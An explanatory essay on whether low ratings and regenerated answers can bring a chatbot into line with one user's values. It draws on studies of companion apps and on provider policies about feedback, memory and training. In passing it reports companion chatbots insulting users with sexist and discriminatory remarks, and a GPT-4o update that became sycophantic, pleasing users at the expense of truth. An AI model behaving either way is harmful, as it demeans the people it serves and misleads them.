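# Can low ratings and regenerated answers bring a chatbot into line with one user's values?

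## What a low rating and a regenerated answer are, and what each could change

Many chatbots have controls beside each answer for rating or regenerating it. A low rating can be a thumbs-down, a "dislike" or a low star score. Regenerating an answer replaces it in the conversation with a new answer to the same message. Most people use these controls to report a bad answer or get a better one, but some want the chatbot to stop going against something they believe in.

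Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend or a romantic partner. A woman wrote on Reddit that when she asked her companion to listen to her, it replied, "I don't have to listen to anything you say. You're just a woman." Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) collected this complaint and 76 others for *User-Driven Value Alignment*, and interviewed 20 people who had tried to correct such remarks. The woman could give the reply one star, press "regenerate" and get a civil answer. Whether that would change anything beyond the text on her screen depends on what the product does with those two clicks.

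### How a chat model produces an answer

The chatbot runs on a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every user, hence the term "shared weights". The model's context is the conversation so far and anything the product adds, such as a description of the character. To answer a message, the model uses the weights and its context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because the model draws tokens at random, the same question can produce different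 answers.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | context, weights) × P(token 2 | context, token 1, weights) × …

The probabilities of a chatbot's possible answers depend only on the model's weights, the context, and settings that the provider chooses, such as how much randomness to allow. A click can therefore alter later answers only if it leads to a change in the context or the weights. The simplest form of regeneration draws a new answer from the same probabilities, without first changing either.

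### Values and tastes

Fan and colleagues use Borning and Muller's definition of a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Value alignment, in this sense, means making a system's behaviour fit a person's or group's values. A taste in style concerns how an answer is written, such as its length or use of emoji. Digi, a companion maker, refers to such tastes on its help page *Downvoting* when it notes that some people prefer narrative answers and others short ones.

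Another complaint in the same collection came from a woman on the Chinese site Douban. She was chatting with a character whose profile praised self-reliance, and it told her that when a woman faces difficulties, a man will always be there for her. She objected to what the remark implies about women. A reader who cared only about style would have no reason to mark it down, because it is short and friendly.

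Engineers who train on user reactions also have to separate style from substance. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers track length, formatting and emoji separately, so that training does not increase these instead of improving quality. But quality in that project mostly means how engaging an answer is, so fully separating it from style would still not isolate anyone's values.

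### Four places where feedback can leave a trace

The current context is the quickest to change. Once the woman has regenerated the answer, the model computes its next reply from a conversation that contains the civil answer instead of the insult. Backtracking deletes the conversation from a chosen point on, and rewriting lets the user edit the chatbot's answer by hand and continue from there. All three take effect immediately, for one user, in one conversation. A star rating is not part of the conversation's text, so it is not part of the model's input unless the product copies it in.

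Changes to the context last until the conversation ends or outgrows the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, puts the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels. How much a change helps depends on the user's habits. Someone who opens a new chat for every question loses it within minutes, while one of the companion users in the interviews typically keeps talking to the same companion for about three months.

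Memory carries information about a user into that person's later conversations. The product stores it as notes and adds them to the context, without changing the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the notes can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files and connected apps. Ratings are not on the list. So, as far as OpenAI's description goes, memory can draw on a typed objection such as "don't talk about women that way" but not on a thumbs-down alone.

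A saved memory lasts until someone deletes it, even if the chat it came from is deleted. The information ChatGPT draws from old chats is less stable because ChatGPT keeps updating what it remembers. ChatGPT also selects what seems relevant to each answer, so it may not use a stored preference in a conversation where it was needed.

Memory is one kind of per-user state, which is anything a product stores for one user that changes only that user's answers. Besides notes, a product could keep a preference vector, a list of numbers representing the person's likes and dislikes, or a small set of extra weights loaded only for that person. The usual technique for extra weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the main model frozen and trains a small addition to it. Transformer compares the memory one such addition needs to that of a short phone video. Per-user state could take effect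 as soon as the product updates it and last as long as the product keeps it.

OpenAI already keeps a personal record of feedback in ChatGPT Pulse, a daily feed of topics that ChatGPT researches for the user. People can rate topics up or down, and view or delete their feedback history. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, the feature "remembers your feedback for next time". But this feedback affects which topics appear in the feed, which is very different from changing how a companion talks about women.

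Companion makers promise more, and Replika, for example, tells its users that votes on messages help "your Replika" learn, with some delay. It also says that feedback improves conversations for the user and for the whole Replika community. The first promise requires storing something for one person, while the second requires a change that everyone receives. Replika also warns that an update can make a companion seem changed, and advises people to keep chatting and reacting until it feels like itself again. If that is accurate, a new version of the model can disturb what a user had built up, and she has to redo part of the work.

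The shared weights are the last of the four places. A change there reaches every user, arrives with a new version of the model and lasts until further training alters it. A click doesn't change the weights directly. Transformer points out that a leading model's weights stay frozen after release, and that telling the model it did a good job does not affect them. But a click can add a conversation to the training data for the next version. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when a ChatGPT user rates an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if that user has opted out of training. *Constraining Participation* (2024) treats such feedback as a more active and voluntary way of taking part in a model's development than having one's text in a training set.

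*Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for people who build characters on its site, lists four influences on a character's replies, which are the character's written attributes, the user's persona, the current conversation and star ratings. According to the guide, feedback works slowly. The guide ties ratings to the character, and many people may talk to the same character, so one user's ratings might change the replies other users get.

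### How training on human feedback works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process. Engineers start with a base model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

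The scores come from reward signals, and a company combines several of them. OpenAI asks whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. In simplified form:

total score = a × correctness + b × safety + c × user approval + …

The engineers choose a, b and c, and their relative sizes shape the resulting model. If c is small, even a million thumbs-down may change the model very little.

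No user is present during training to rate a model's answers, so engineers record real users' reactions and train a second model to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) labels each answer, together with its context, 1 for a positive reaction and 0 for a negative one. It uses the heart emoji as its example. Users rarely give hearts, but a large product still collects enough to train on, and hearts are easy to interpret and correlated with longer-term satisfaction.

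Another kind of stand-in learns from comparisons. Someone sees two answers and picks the better one, and the scoring model learns to give each answer a number such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. A regeneration could also supply a pair of answers for comparison, if the provider chose to treat the discarded answer as the less preferred one. The click would then count as implicit feedback, which is behaviour that suggests how satisfied a user is without a rating.

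Providers use these signals differently. Nie and colleagues mention regeneration among the behaviours they observe, and they trained predictors for several signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They used only two of these predictors, for thumbs-up and for whether the user continues the conversation, to select training examples. Their main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their interests. Ratings can therefore affect the shared weights, but users can't assume that they will.

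### Why the change does not come at the click

A company could in principle adjust the weights after every rating, but new training can overwrite what a model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Users who wanted a racist chatbot could also use their ratings to make it racist. Finally, single reactions are noisy, so training requires a great many of them to distinguish a pattern from chance.

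Before releasing an update, OpenAI also puts the candidate model through automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff, then shows it to a small share of users. It released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year. After its chatbot's public launch, Meta tested about one new version a month, each in a seven-day trial against the version then in use. One of those eight versions got an excellent score from the scoring model trained on user traffic, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the trial. If every adjustment had gone live untested, users would have had to discover such failures themselves.

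The delay can be much shorter. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, trained on how users respond to the current one. Each round still pools billions of tokens from user interactions and ends with tests before release. A programmer who gives feedback in the morning might see its effects that afternoon, but the same changes would reach all the model's users.

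### Individual-level correction and model-level training

Individual-level correction changes how the chatbot later answers the person who gave the feedback, and no one else. Memory and other per-user state can make the change last across conversations, while an edit to the context lasts only until the conversation ends. In model-level training, a provider uses many users' data to change the shared weights, which affects all users.

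A user can easily confuse a change made for her with a change made for everyone. If the woman rates sexist replies for three months and they become rarer, the product may have stored something about her, or the company may have released a new model in the meantime. To find out which, she would have to start a fresh conversation and compare the replies with what the same character gives someone who has never rated anything. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a research project from Meta, describes agents that learn from one person's feedback during use and keep the results in a memory for that person.

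Some people think low ratings and regenerations already bring a chatbot into line with the user's values. Others think they serve the provider and do little for the user. A third group thinks they could work if products learned from each user separately. The disagreement depends on whether regenerating an answer changes later answers, how much a low rating reveals about a person's values, whose values the shared model moves towards when it is trained on ratings, and whether a chatbot's values should follow one person's ratings at all.

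## The view that users can correct a chatbot this way

One argument for letting users correct a chatbot is that they are better placed than developers to notice when it goes wrong. Developers train a model on general rules, such as that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless, but they can't foresee every conversation in which it will fail. The user sees a remark in context and knows whether it offends her. Fan and colleagues coined the term "user-driven value alignment" for the practice in which users identify, challenge and try to correct answers they find harmful, hoping to guide the chatbot towards their own values.

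One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees shows why a user might correct a chatbot better than a general rule could. When a companion became offensive, this participant sometimes rewrote the character as a gentleman or an independent woman. But when they had chosen to chat with a playboy, they found some prejudice fitting and even interesting. A rule against sexist remarks would apply to both conversations, while the user can choose to correct only the first. The researchers add that a user can keep correcting over many exchanges, which they think can "potentially" influence how that companion behaves later.

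### The complaints and the interviews

Fan and colleagues searched Reddit, TikTok and five Chinese platforms for complaints about discriminatory companions. They chose 77 posts that described an incident clearly and had set off a lot of discussion. Misogyny came up in 48 of them and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30, with some overlap. Other complaints were about racism or contempt for fat, disabled or poor people. Because the researchers picked posts that stood out, these numbers don't measure how often companions make such remarks.

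The researchers recruited 20 interviewees by writing to people who had posted complaints. All had used companion apps for more than six months, for at least five hours a week. Each video interview lasted one to two hours and included a practical part in which participants thought aloud as they typed. They first went back to the companion that had offended them and tried to correct it, then looked for a new one that might make discriminatory remarks. The researchers watched how the replies changed, so they didn't have to rely only on participants' memories. But they could not tell from a session of that length whether a correction still held a month later.

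### Seven strategies

Fan and colleagues sorted what the participants did into seven strategies, and most people used several.

| Strategy | What the user does | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Backtrack, regenerate or rewrite | Deletes part of the conversation, asks for a new answer or edits the answer | 6 backtracked; 6 regenerated or rewrote |
| Give low scores | Chooses one star or clicks "dislike" | 9 |
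| Reason and preach | Explains why the remark is wrong, as a teacher or parent would | 11 |
| Persuade gently | Keeps a kind tone and expects the companion to mirror it | 6 |
| Express anger | Tells the companion off and demands an apology | 7 |
| Change the character | Edits the personality, backstory or sample dialogue | 8 |
| Step out of the role | Objects in brackets, for example after "OOC" (out of character) | No total; examples from 4 |

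The nine who gave low scores either chose one star and wrote their reasons or clicked "dislike". One wanted the developers to know about the problem, because users have limited control and need the engineers' help. Another called the companion "communal", meaning it learns from everyone, and reasoned that "if we good users continuously improve it, other users will also benefit". Both hoped to change the shared product.

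Users who regenerated or rewrote answers were trying to correct their own companion. Some replaced an insult with an apology, such as "I'm sorry, I know I was wrong". One believed that the AI "gradually learns and imitates our way of speaking" from such examples. Another would regenerate an answer several times, because they felt an imperfect system deserves a chance to correct its mistakes, and was disappointed if every new answer was also discriminatory.

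Backtracking was the most thorough technical fix, but unlike the other controls, it also deleted everything that came after the insult. One woman, who had held a virtual wedding with her companion, compared this to making a boyfriend forget several months because of something he said in anger. Users like her want to keep part of what backtracking deletes.

### Machine, baby and cosplayer

Fan and colleagues found that three views of the AI lay behind these choices. Seventeen participants described it as a machine that runs on algorithms and data. In this view, a sexist remark comes from bad training data, poor design or the developers' prejudices, so the natural response is to remove the faulty output or report it to the people who can fix the machine.

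All 20 also spoke of the companion as a baby that picks up good or bad habits from whoever talks to it. Six worried that other users were corrupting it. A Reddit user, in a post with 529 upvotes, asked who had taught the bots misogyny and guessed that they must be learning it from users. People who believe this also hope that patient users can teach a companion good habits, so they explain, coax or scold.

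Eleven participants saw the chatbot as a cosplayer, someone dressed up and playing a character. They attributed its prejudice to the role, and expected a "domineering CEO" or an emperor to be arrogant. These users edited the character's description or stepped outside the story to object.

Many participants pictured the AI in more than one way, and Fan and colleagues caution that a person's picture of it does not always match their strategy. Still, the 17 who described the AI as a machine are the same 17 who gave low scores, backtracked, regenerated or rewrote, and all 20 participants used at least one form of argument. This fits the idea that the picture leads to the strategy. But people may also describe the AI in whatever terms suit what they already do, and the researchers identified both the pictures and the strategies from the same interviews.

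Training data and character descriptions both shape a companion's replies, so the pictures of it as a machine and as a cosplayer are partly right. The picture of it as a baby combines two claims. A companion does adapt to one user within a conversation, but whether it also picks up habits from strangers depends on which conversations the provider trains on, and users can't see which ones those are.

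### What the participants saw change

The effects of the quick fixes faded soonest. One participant called the effect of backtracking "temporary" because the companion soon said something unpleasant again, and could imagine eventually giving up on it out of exhaustion. Another thought backtracking did little unless the user also explained what was wrong. Stepping out of the role usually brought an immediate apology, but a participant who had tried it felt that the character's underlying bias remained. Editing the character's description worked better. A participant who added lines about politeness and respect for women found discriminatory remarks less likely afterwards, though another warned that insults from earlier in the conversation could still affect later replies.

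Fan and colleagues report that one participant thought a single low rating "might not have much effect" but that several could make offensive replies less common. It isn't clear whether the participant meant several ratings from one user or ratings from many users.

Participants thought most highly of patient argument. One said that teaching a companion usually works for a long time if the user goes slowly, as with a child. Another described companions that argued back at first but eventually agreed completely. But two participants argued with a companion for hours without changing its attitude, and Fan and colleagues report that both suffered significant psychological harm.

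The way a model uses its context may explain why arguing with a companion seemed to have a longer-lasting effect than backtracking. Backtracking removes the insult from the conversation but leaves the character description that made it likely. When a user argues instead, every message about respect stays in the context and can influence later replies. A companion could therefore behave better for weeks without any change to the model's weights.

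One participant came close to testing this. After the participant had talked gently with a companion for a long time, it became milder and less likely to make discriminatory remarks. The participant guessed that the character's introduction and opening lines had at first determined about 80% of its personality and the conversation 20%, and that these shares had reversed over time. But when the participant talked to the same character from a new account, some of the discriminatory remarks came back.

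The percentages are only an impression, but a conversation does make up a larger share of what the model reads as it grows. The new account lacked both the long conversation and anything the product might have stored about the user, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A fresh chat from the old account could have separated them. The comparison does suggest that the improvement was limited to this user and had not reached other people who talked to the character. This supports the view that a user can correct her own companion, but not the hope that good users improve it for everyone. It also provides little evidence about the rating buttons, since this participant credited the conversation for the improvement.

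### How far this evidence goes

Fan and colleagues write about low ratings with more confidence than their evidence supports. They say that a low rating counts as negative feedback, and that the model adjusts its parameters to make similar sentences less likely. Training on ratings can work roughly like that, but the study did not test whether any companion app trains its model this way. Its evidence came from users, who can't observe a company's training.

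They are more careful about the strategies as a whole. They say that they studied only how effective the strategies seemed to users in the short term, and they call for controlled experiments and longer studies. Suppose a companion makes an offensive remark in one reply out of 20, at random. The chance that the next ten replies are all inoffensive is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A user who objects to an offensive remark would then see ten inoffensive replies more often than not, even if the objection did nothing. To find out whether a strategy works, researchers would have to compare users who tried it with others who met the same remark and carried on without responding to it.

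The sample also favours people who think correction is worth the effort. The researchers looked for users who had complained publicly, had tried to change a companion, and still spent hours with these apps every week. Their accounts are good evidence of what committed users try and why, but much weaker evidence of how often it works.

### Arguing with a companion, with help

Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Minion*, had people face a larger and more systematic set of conflicts. They began with 146 complaint posts about companions and sorted them by the value at stake. The largest group, 37 posts, concerned universalism, which in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values covers tolerance and equal treatment. They built 40 scenarios from such posts on Character.AI and Talkie, another companion app. Each scenario had its own character, whose introduction and opening lines set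 up a conflict, such as a boyfriend who objects to his girlfriend's short skirt.

Minion is a browser extension with a help button. When a user clicks it, a language model reads the character's description and the conversation and offers four possible replies. The replies draw on eight approaches, which include proposing a compromise, appealing to agreed rules, threatening to leave and explaining why a remark is wrong. The user can send one or write her own. For a week, 22 experienced companion users took on one or two conflicts a day, for $2 per task.

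The participants decided for themselves whether a conflict was resolved, using four criteria. The companion should change its behaviour, apologise, and show respect for the participant's values, and the participant should not have to give up those values. By this measure they resolved 258 of 274 conflicts, or 94%.

Fan and colleagues do not treat that figure as proof that Minion works. Nobody attempted the same conflicts without the tool. Participants were told what outcome to aim for, and a conflict counted as resolved if the companion gave way in the short term, even if it might return to its old behaviour later. An apology is also easy to get from a language model, as the interviews about stepping out of the role suggested.

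Minion's eight approaches are all messages that the user adds to the conversation by typing or selecting them, not ratings or regenerations. The study therefore supports a narrower claim, that people can often persuade a companion to change its position within one conversation. It does not show whether rating or regenerating answers has any effect.

In ten of the 16 failures, the companion kept expressing an extreme prejudice or insisting on controlling the user, and five of these involved contempt for the poor. In three others the companion's replies broke down, and in one of those it repeated the same few phrases. The platform blocked the companion's reply in two more. In the last, the character admitted to cheating, and the participant gave up because they saw no point in staying with him. Participants also found disputes about discrimination and tradition harder to settle than disputes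 about horror films or junk food. If that holds more widely, users have the most trouble correcting a chatbot when they care about a value and not just a taste.

Even the successes took work. A conflict lasted 23.5 turns on average, about 12 of them messages from the participant, and the longest lasted 81. One participant who used to find such arguments exhausting said a tool like Minion would have helped. They were also uncomfortable with how manipulative they became in these conversations, which was nothing like their behaviour in real relationships. Another was frightened when a companion would not change its position. Fan and colleagues describe users choosing their tone, explaining their values and coping with the emotional effects, with no assurance that the companion can learn from any of it. They conclude that platforms should not rely on users to do this work.

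### What other users believe their feedback does

The belief that users train their companions extends well beyond these two groups. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 22,374 posts from the Character.AI community on Reddit by theme. About 6% concerned training a character to behave as the user wanted. Some of these users wrote detailed descriptions or sample dialogue. One thought that editing a reply would make the next one more like the edited version, and another warned that a person who writes only single sentences will get single sentences back. In a different group of posts, a user dealt with lapses of logic by swiping for new answers, deleting messages or editing words out "until it gets the hint".

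Much of this could be true within a single conversation, but the word "training" makes it sound more permanent. A user who says she has trained her bot may have changed only how it responds in her current conversation.

Users of general chatbots seem to think less about correcting values. *Constraining Participation* reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after the product's release. About 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At the time, users who regenerated an answer were prompted to say whether the new one was better, worse or the same, and 63% of respondents had done so. The 152 respondents who had also written comments were asked why. Their main motive was to contribute to AI development, and expressing a social or ethical concern came last among the listed reasons. Nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the issue they raised had been addressed. They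 resemble the companion user who rated answers to help others, but few had a moral complaint in mind.

More recent interviews show that people interpret the same feedback button differently. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) asked 13 eBay users to try a feedback tool for the site's AI features. Some saw at once that feedback could help fine-tune a model, while others doubted that anyone would read it or fix the problem. Participants readily chose the thumbs buttons when the scenario involved an unhelpful answer. When they thought the problem was more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked for a way to report it instead, especially if they saw the thumbs as just a vote. Someone who thinks this way might not use a thumbs-down to object to a sexist remark.

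Many people have no settled belief about what their feedback does. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users, five of whom had little experience with complex tasks. Those five had not realised that they could give feedback, or said that ChatGPT had never asked them for it. The experienced users objected to wrong answers, but several found that the chatbot apologised and then repeated itself. Most often they rephrased the request, and if that failed they started a new conversation, switched to another chatbot or did the task themselves. One stopped giving feedback after a chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice.

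These users were mostly trying to get work done and had no companion whose shared history they wanted to save. But their experience shows that the more hopeful accounts probably leave out people who gave up early. Fan and colleagues interviewed people attached enough to a companion to keep trying. Anyone who quit after the second bad answer would have had little reason to post about it or to answer the researchers' invitation.

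## The view that ratings serve the provider and not the person who gives them

People who hold this view see a rating as information for the company. A thumbs-down can show engineers that an answer went wrong and may help them build a better model, but the person who clicked benefits no more than any other user. The users of companion chatbots whom Fan and colleagues interviewed could only guess what their ratings did. The companies know, and several describe it in privacy notices and help pages. These documents cover what a company may do with a rating, which isn't always what it does, but they are more direct evidence than a user's impression that her companion has become politer.

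### What the company receives

When ChatGPT users who have opted out of training rate a response, the rating counts as permission for OpenAI to train on that conversation. OpenAI also doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but one way for them to share some is to give feedback in the Playground, a page where programmers try out its models.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of its chatbot Claude clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, along with any custom style or preferences the user had set. It may use the feedback to analyse how well its services work, do research, study user behaviour and train models. It does not list among these purposes adjusting Claude for the person who clicked.

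Anthropic does not train on conversations from commercial plans by default, but it can if a user rates a response. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for everyone in the organisation. Employers have good reason to consider this, since one employee's rating can send Anthropic a whole conversation about company business.

Google collects more than the rated conversation. Users of its chatbot, Gemini, can turn off a setting called Keep Activity to stop Google from training on their new chats, unless they send feedback. If they do, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Someone who rates a reply in the evening may therefore also send Google an unrelated conversation from that morning.

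According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, specially trained teams review feedback. Users can give a reason for a "Bad response", such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a comment. Google says that when reviewers look at chats to improve the service, they assess whether answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful. They also suggest better answers, which the company uses to improve its models.

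In a process like this, the user flags an answer but someone else decides what it should have been. Suppose a vegan marks down a recipe for roast lamb because she thinks it wrong to eat animals. A reviewer who finds the recipe accurate and safe has no reason to suggest a different one. Even if she explained her objection in a comment, the reviewer would still apply Google's criteria.

### Why de-linking rules out a personal correction

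A rating can change the later answers a person gets only if the product stores it with something that identifies her, retrieves it when she returns, and uses it to adjust those answers.

The second of these steps fails because Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it. When the same user opens a new chat, nothing connects her to the rating she gave last week. Anthropic can still act on her feedback but can't use it to tailor the chatbot to her.

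A conversation could still contain clues to who wrote it, such as a name or a home town, and a company could try to use them to match it with the user's other chats. Anthropic says it does not combine feedback with a user's other conversations. If it follows this policy, the rating buttons in Claude cannot correct the model for an individual user.

The rating can also benefit the user through model-level training, since she will get the next version of Claude along with everyone else. It might even help her more than most people. The stored conversation includes preferences she had set, and if many users give low ratings to answers that ignored their stated preferences, training could make the model follow such preferences more closely. She would benefit as long as she kept hers in her settings, but so would a user with the same preferences who had never rated anything.

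De-linking also benefits users, because a list of the answers a person found offensive could reveal her religion, politics or sexuality. To correct answers for each user, a company would have to keep some record of this kind under her account. Under Anthropic's policy, users don't get personal correction, but the company also avoids using such a record, so the policy doesn't show that it is indifferent to the people who rate.

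OpenAI's public commitment is looser. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but this does not commit it to separating every rating from the account it came from. Its policy leaves room for using ratings to personalize responses, and ChatGPT's memory would be the natural place to do so.

### What ChatGPT's memory learns from

The sources that OpenAI lists for memory, from past chats to connected apps, do not include ratings of answers. OpenAI says only that memory "can include" these sources, so the omission doesn't prove that ratings play no part. But OpenAI also explains how to remove remembered information from each place that may hold it, by deleting a chat, a saved memory or a file, or by disconnecting an app. It gives no such instruction for ratings, which would be strange if memory used them.

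ChatGPT does let users give feedback on memory. Below an answer that used personal information, it may show the sources, such as an old chat or an email, and on some plans the user can mark each one as relevant or not relevant. In doing so, the user judges ChatGPT's choice of source. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant for her brother's birthday and ChatGPT brings up an old chat about her own diet. She can address the mistake by marking that chat as not relevant. But if ChatGPT makes a contemptuous remark about women, there may be no source to mark, because the remark can come from the weights that all users share.

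Users can also open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and type a correction, or choose "Don't mention this again" for a particular item. The second option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the item up but leaves the original chat in place. Both controls let a user change the answers she gets later without rating any.

ChatGPT now writes much of this memory without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the system developed. The first version, from April 2024, saved notes during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through a user's past conversations to identify what to remember. At first it supplemented the saved notes. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a more capable memory system built on dreaming, starting with paying users in the United States.

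The new system also revises what it has stored. After the user's July trip to Singapore, for example, it changes a note that she is going into a note that she went. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

A user who wants to correct ChatGPT's values no longer has to ask it to remember her corrections. If she writes "don't talk about women that way" in the middle of a conversation, the background process can save that instruction. The preferences OpenAI wants memory to follow include instructions about how ChatGPT should respond, personal constraints, such as being vegetarian, and facts that imply a preference, such as where the user lives.

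OpenAI measured how well three generations of ChatGPT's memory followed users' preferences. In a typical test, a user whose past chats show that she is vegetarian asks for meal ideas, and the evaluation checks whether the suggestions suit her. The score rose from 31.4% with the first system to 71.3% with the 2026 system, according to The Decoder. razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* gives the 2025 system's score as 55.3%. Recall of facts about the user rose from 41.5% to 67.9% and then 82.8% over the same three generations.

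These large gains show that correcting a chatbot for one user can work when that user puts a preference into words. ChatGPT still fell short in more than a quarter of the preference tests. The preferences in OpenAI's examples are also easier to follow than a moral objection. It is easy to tell whether a recipe contains meat, but a request to respect women applies to an open-ended range of topics, and the model has to recognise when it matters. The scores don't show how well ChatGPT would handle such a request.

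### The promise of real-time feedback

When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update in April 2025, it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised to let users "give real-time feedback to directly influence their interactions" and choose from several default personalities.

In the same statement, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down as signals it uses to teach its models, and presented real-time feedback separately as a future feature. OpenAI would have had little reason to promise that feature if the thumbs had already changed a user's own interactions directly. It did not explain in the statement what form the feedback would take or how long its effects would last.

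Some of OpenAI's current tools let a user influence her own later conversations. Ratings in ChatGPT Pulse shape the feed of the user who gives them. The memory summary that came with the 2026 system accepts typed corrections, and OpenAI says users can also give instructions there about which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. But Pulse ratings select topics, and the memory summary requires the user to write down what she wants. Neither tool uses a thumbs-down on an ordinary answer to correct later answers for the person who gave it.

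### Gemini and Meta AI

Google's policy is harder to interpret than Anthropic's because it depends on the user's settings. Google keeps feedback that staff have reviewed separate from the user's account. But when Keep Activity is on, it also saves feedback as part of the user's activity, which it uses to personalise the service in some regions and under some settings. The policy would therefore allow a rating to influence that user's later answers. However, Google's explanation of Gemini's memory feature says that Gemini generates "personalized insights" from past chats, and does not mention ratings.

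Google tells people to correct Gemini by sending it a message. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's account of a feature that draws on a user's email, photos and other data, Venkatachary (2026) suggests one such as "remember that I don't eat meat". He also lists missed corrections as a known problem, especially when the wording is ambiguous. A user might say that she doesn't usually eat steak and still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

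Gemini may make the opposite error too, relying too heavily on something it has learned about a user. Someone who likes coffee shops may ask for a trip to Australia and get an itinerary full of them. Gemini can also treat a receipt for concert tickets as evidence of a user's taste in music when she bought them for her brother. Venkatachary gives these as examples of problems that Google is working on. They show that correcting a chatbot for one user involves both storing information about that person and using it only when it is relevant.

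Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Meta's other apps, learns about a user in much the same way. In an example from Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025), the assistant suggests an omelette for breakfast and the user answers that she is vegan. The assistant can then remember this when it suggests later recipes. She rejected the omelette because of a value, and the correction lasts because she gave that reason in the chat. The assistant would not have learned from a thumbs-down that she was vegan.

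Meta says she can remove the detail by writing "Forget that I'm a vegan" or by deleting it in her settings, though the assistant may still mention it if it came up recently. Meta also personalises answers using her age, her gender and interests it infers from her activity, including the posts and ads she interacts with. So her behaviour elsewhere on Meta's platforms can affect what the assistant tells her, even if she never rates its answers.

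Meta's statements about improving its AI are more general. Meta uses people's interactions with its AIs for that purpose, and it says it may also use customers' messages and feedback when a business answers them with Meta's AI. These statements describe a benefit to the product and give no reason to expect an effect specific to the person giving feedback, though they don't rule one out.

### Companion apps that promise more

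Makers of companion apps are more likely to tell users that feedback will change their own chatbot. Replika calls feedback on messages the easiest way to teach a companion. Besides upvoting or downvoting a message, users can mark it as "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive". The "offensive" label distinguishes insults from dull replies, so it would be more useful for correcting values than a downvote. Replika does not explain where it stores reactions or how they affect later messages. Users can't easily check whether their feedback changes their own companion, because the companion could seem to improve in much the same way if Replika pooled everyone's votes.

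Digi, another companion app, told its users in 2024 that downvoting teaches the companion how best to respond to them. It also said their chats "CANNOT be tied to you" because it anonymises user information. Both statements can be true if the app keeps a user's votes with her companion while staff see only anonymous copies. But Digi describes in most detail how its staff look for trends across conversations and check what led to a downvote.

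Digi also asked users to vote on whether a reply was in character, not on its truth or values. They were to downvote replies that were out of character. If a reply was in character but contained a factual error, they were to upvote it and correct the error in the conversation. The advice doesn't cover remarks that are offensive but in character, which many of the companion users complained about.

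Character.AI's guide, *Character Book*, ties star ratings to the character and not to the person who gives them. The persona is the part that belongs to one user, and she writes it herself.

Caveduck, an app for chatting with fictional characters, lets users rewrite a character's reply and says the AI will learn from these edits to improve future responses. This claim has better support than the claims about votes, because an edited reply stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. Caveduck doesn't say whether the effect extends to new conversations, which would require storing the edit or training on it.

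### How to test a rating button

Replika, Digi and Caveduck offer no measurements to back up these promises. OpenAI's memory evaluations are close to the test a rating button would need, because they check whether something a user expressed earlier affects a later answer. Researchers could replace the stated preference with a click on the rating button, and with enough accounts they could run the test without access to a company's systems.

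The researchers would begin with new accounts that match in every way they can control, including subscription, country, language and stated age. Each account would have the same conversations, using prompts that often produce the kind of remark they want to study. They would randomly assign each account either to give every objectionable answer a low rating or to leave it unrated. In both groups, they would leave the comment box empty and would not regenerate, edit or reply to those answers, since any of these would change the conversation. Digi advises users to downvote and regenerate together, but a test that did both could not separate their effects.

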